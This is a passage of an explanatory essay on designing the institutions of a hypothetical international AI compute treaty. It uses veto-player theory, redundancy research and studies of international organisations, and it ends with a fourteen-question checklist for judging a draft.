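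The number of veto players matters less than what they want. Suppose the limit on training runs is 10^25 calculations, and the assembly and council must both agree to change it. The assembly wants 10^23 and the council wants 10^24. Each accepts any limit closer to its preference than the current one, measured in powers of ten. The council therefore accepts anything between 10^23 and 10^25, and the assembly accepts anything between 10^21 and 10^25, so they can agree on any limit between 10^23 and 10^25.

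If the scientific panel also gets a veto and prefers a limit of 10^23.5, it accepts anything between 10^22 and 10^25, so the range that all three accept stays the same. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed" because its preference lies between those of the others. A panel that preferred 10^24.5 would accept only limits between 10^24 and 10^25, which would halve the range that all three accept.

The example also shows that adding the panel that prefers 10^24.5 makes it matter less who proposes the limit. With only the assembly and council, the assembly would propose a limit just above 10^23, while the council would propose 10^24. With the panel, either would propose about 10^24. Tsebelis (2002) concludes in *Veto Players* that, in general, controlling the agenda matters less when there is less room for change.

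A drafter should not remove an absorbed body just because it blocks nothing today. If someone captured both the assembly and the council and tried to raise the limit to 10^26, the panel that prefers 10^23.5 could still refuse. The panel is a useful safeguard only if the same person could not capture it too. Tsebelis quotes a related argument that James Madison made in 1788, that "sinister combinations" between two legislative chambers become less likely the more the chambers differ. But chambers that differ also find it harder to agree on anything, including sensible changes.

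### Who gains from delay

Like consensus voting, a system with many vetoes favours whoever prefers the default, which is what happens when nobody can agree. Tsebelis takes no general view on whether such stability is good, because that depends on what it preserves. He argues that many veto players keep budget deficits high in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in one used to low deficits, such as Switzerland.

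The sample design has different defaults for different powers. If the bodies that issue permits disagree, the laboratory must wait, so it has a reason to supply better evidence. If the assembly cannot agree on a lower compute threshold, the existing one stays, and laboratories can keep training up to it.

The old threshold also becomes looser every year. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a two-year deadlock over a threshold of 10^24 would let laboratories build what had previously taken 9 × 10^24. A laboratory that wanted weaker rules could therefore get them by postponing the vote twice, without having to win it.

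To correct this, the threshold could fall to a quarter of its level each year, slightly faster than the threefold trend, unless the assembly voted to keep it. Delay would then help those who want stricter limits. They might block a sensible exception, and the limit could become needlessly tight if training methods improved more slowly than expected. Erring towards strictness is probably safer, because the assembly can allow a postponed run later. The automatic cuts should still stop well above the size of ordinary research projects.

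The burden of proof also sets a default. Scholefield and colleagues describe two opposite ways to assign it. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and suggests tests that would persuade them, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety". A poor test would leave a laboratory free to proceed if regulators had to prove danger, but would stop it if developers had to prove safety.

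Safety tests for AI are still weak. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Requiring proof of safety could therefore amount to a ban for several years. A treaty should either state that it intends a ban or specify what evidence would be enough for each size of training run.

Tsebelis argues that when legislators cannot act, officials and judges may make policy themselves. If the assembly could not update the threshold, the director-general would have a good excuse to redefine how to count calculations. Reducing deadlock in the assembly therefore also helps prevent the secretariat from making policy itself.

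### Bodies that wait for one another

Duplicate checks can fail because each body expects another to act. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, raised this problem when experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could make the sites less secure.

Sagan identified three ways this could happen. An added part can disable the others, as when a new guard turns out to be working for the thieves. Guards may make less effort because they rely on their colleagues. And managers who feel well protected may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported the first two but not the third. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical model, also found that relying on others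 can make a larger team less reliable than a smaller one.

Suppose one inspection agency knows that it alone is responsible, and it finds 80% of hidden data centres and misses 20%. Suppose a second agency is then added, and the two agencies' successes are independent. If each relaxes and finds only 50%, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If each still finds 80%, they miss only 4%. These figures are also invented, but they show that a second agency can be very valuable or slightly harmful, depending on how it affects the first.

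Bunn accepted in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that guards affect one another's work, but replied that Sagan's argument shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no benefit.

A treaty can keep several investigators if, for each kind of warning, it names one that must respond. For example, the chief inspector might have 24 hours to visit a suspected site or publish a reason for not going, after which a second team could go without permission. Each agency should also publish which sites it has checked, so that no agency wrongly assumes another has checked a site.

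### Choosing the friendliest forum

A divided system also lets actors shop for the body most likely to help them. Cihon and colleagues explain that states can move an issue to a new forum, abandon the old one, or make several forums compete. A government may choose a powerless forum to satisfy voters without accepting any limits. The United States has led most successful moves, because changing forums takes power.

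Weaker actors also sometimes gain from moving an issue to another forum. Campaigners frustrated with slow arms talks helped move the landmine issue to a separate process, which produced the 1997 treaty banning landmines. A rule forcing everyone to stay in one forum would have made that harder.

Under the sample design, a laboratory that is refused a training run in one country might apply again through another. The treaty should keep one register of applications and make a refusal apply everywhere until the laboratory has new evidence. States could promise to bring disputes about training limits only to the treaty's own bodies, unless those bodies fail to act within, say, 120 days. The treaty's only means of stopping a state outside it from offering laboratories laxer rules would be the parties' control over chips.

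### How real organisations perform

The evidence from existing organisations is mixed on whether dividing authority makes them work worse. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* points out that scholars tend to take for granted the prevailing view that more veto players make a government's commitments firmer but its policies harder to adapt.

*Decision-making in international organizations* tested part of it by measuring how the number of decisions made by each of 30 organisations changed between 1980 and 2011. Besides the benefit of majority voting described earlier, it found that giving more authority to independent officials or courts was associated with fewer decisions when outside groups had little access. For the whaling commission in 1991, its model predicts that a typical increase in such delegation would have cut the number of resolutions from six to four.

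The same study found that organisations with more neighbours in their region increased their output over the long term. This is evidence against the idea that many bodies lead to paralysis. But the study counts decisions and does not measure their quality, so ten weak resolutions would score higher than one effective ban.

Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design*, measured the performance of 53 organisations more directly, using ratings by five donor governments. To measure independence from states in practice, he asked the organisations' heads who really prepared the agenda, proposed policies and drafted the budget. Organisations with more of this independence generally performed better. Independence in the formal rules had no clear relationship with performance and was only weakly related to independence in practice (correlation 0.35).

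The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization are both UN agencies with nearly every state as a member, about 4,000 staff and a mandate to improve food security. Yet of the fifty organisations Lall plotted, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average rating and the Food and Agriculture Organization had the fifth-lowest.

Good performance might earn an organisation more freedom. Lall's later book, *Making International Institutions Work*, tries to separate this effect from the effect of freedom on performance. It also finds that organisations are more independent in practice when they work closely with outside partners and when states find their work hard to monitor. Few governments could check an AI inspectorate's work. That could help the inspectorate resist a president, but it would also make a takeover by its own staff harder to notice.

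Most of the organisations Lall studied work in areas such as aid, health and education, and neither study measured how often anyone took over an organisation. The two studies provide decent evidence for majority voting and for independence in practice, but no direct evidence that the sample design would work.

### A checklist for judging a draft

A draft treaty has not yet been put into practice, but readers can check whether its bodies would depend on others for money, jobs or information. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* follows decisions through five stages: setting the agenda, taking the final decision, opting out, ratifying and settling disputes. A reader can do the same for each power in the draft and then work through these questions. If one government could fund or dismiss all the bodies that must agree, good answers to the other questions will not help much.

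1. Who can put a proposal to a vote, and who else can do so if they refuse?
2. Can any actor block a decision alone, especially in its own case?
3. Does one government, company or donor choose, pay or inform more than one of the bodies that must agree?
4. Would removing any of those bodies change which proposals pass? If not, what else does it contribute?
5. What happens if nobody can agree, and who would be pleased?
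6. Do the numerical limits become looser as training methods improve?
7. Do decisions that nobody can undo need more approvals than decisions that people can reverse?
8. Do armed forces and intelligence agencies face the same limits as everyone else?
9. Who must respond to each kind of warning, by when, and who acts if they do not?
10. Can a laboratory take a refused application to another country or body?
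11. How much of the inspection budget would disappear if the largest payer left?
12. Which office would stop the most kinds of takeover, and who would replace it if someone captured it?
13. Can the parties repair a bad rule without letting two or three states rewrite everyone's obligations?
14. How much could a state train between announcing that it will leave and the end of its inspections?
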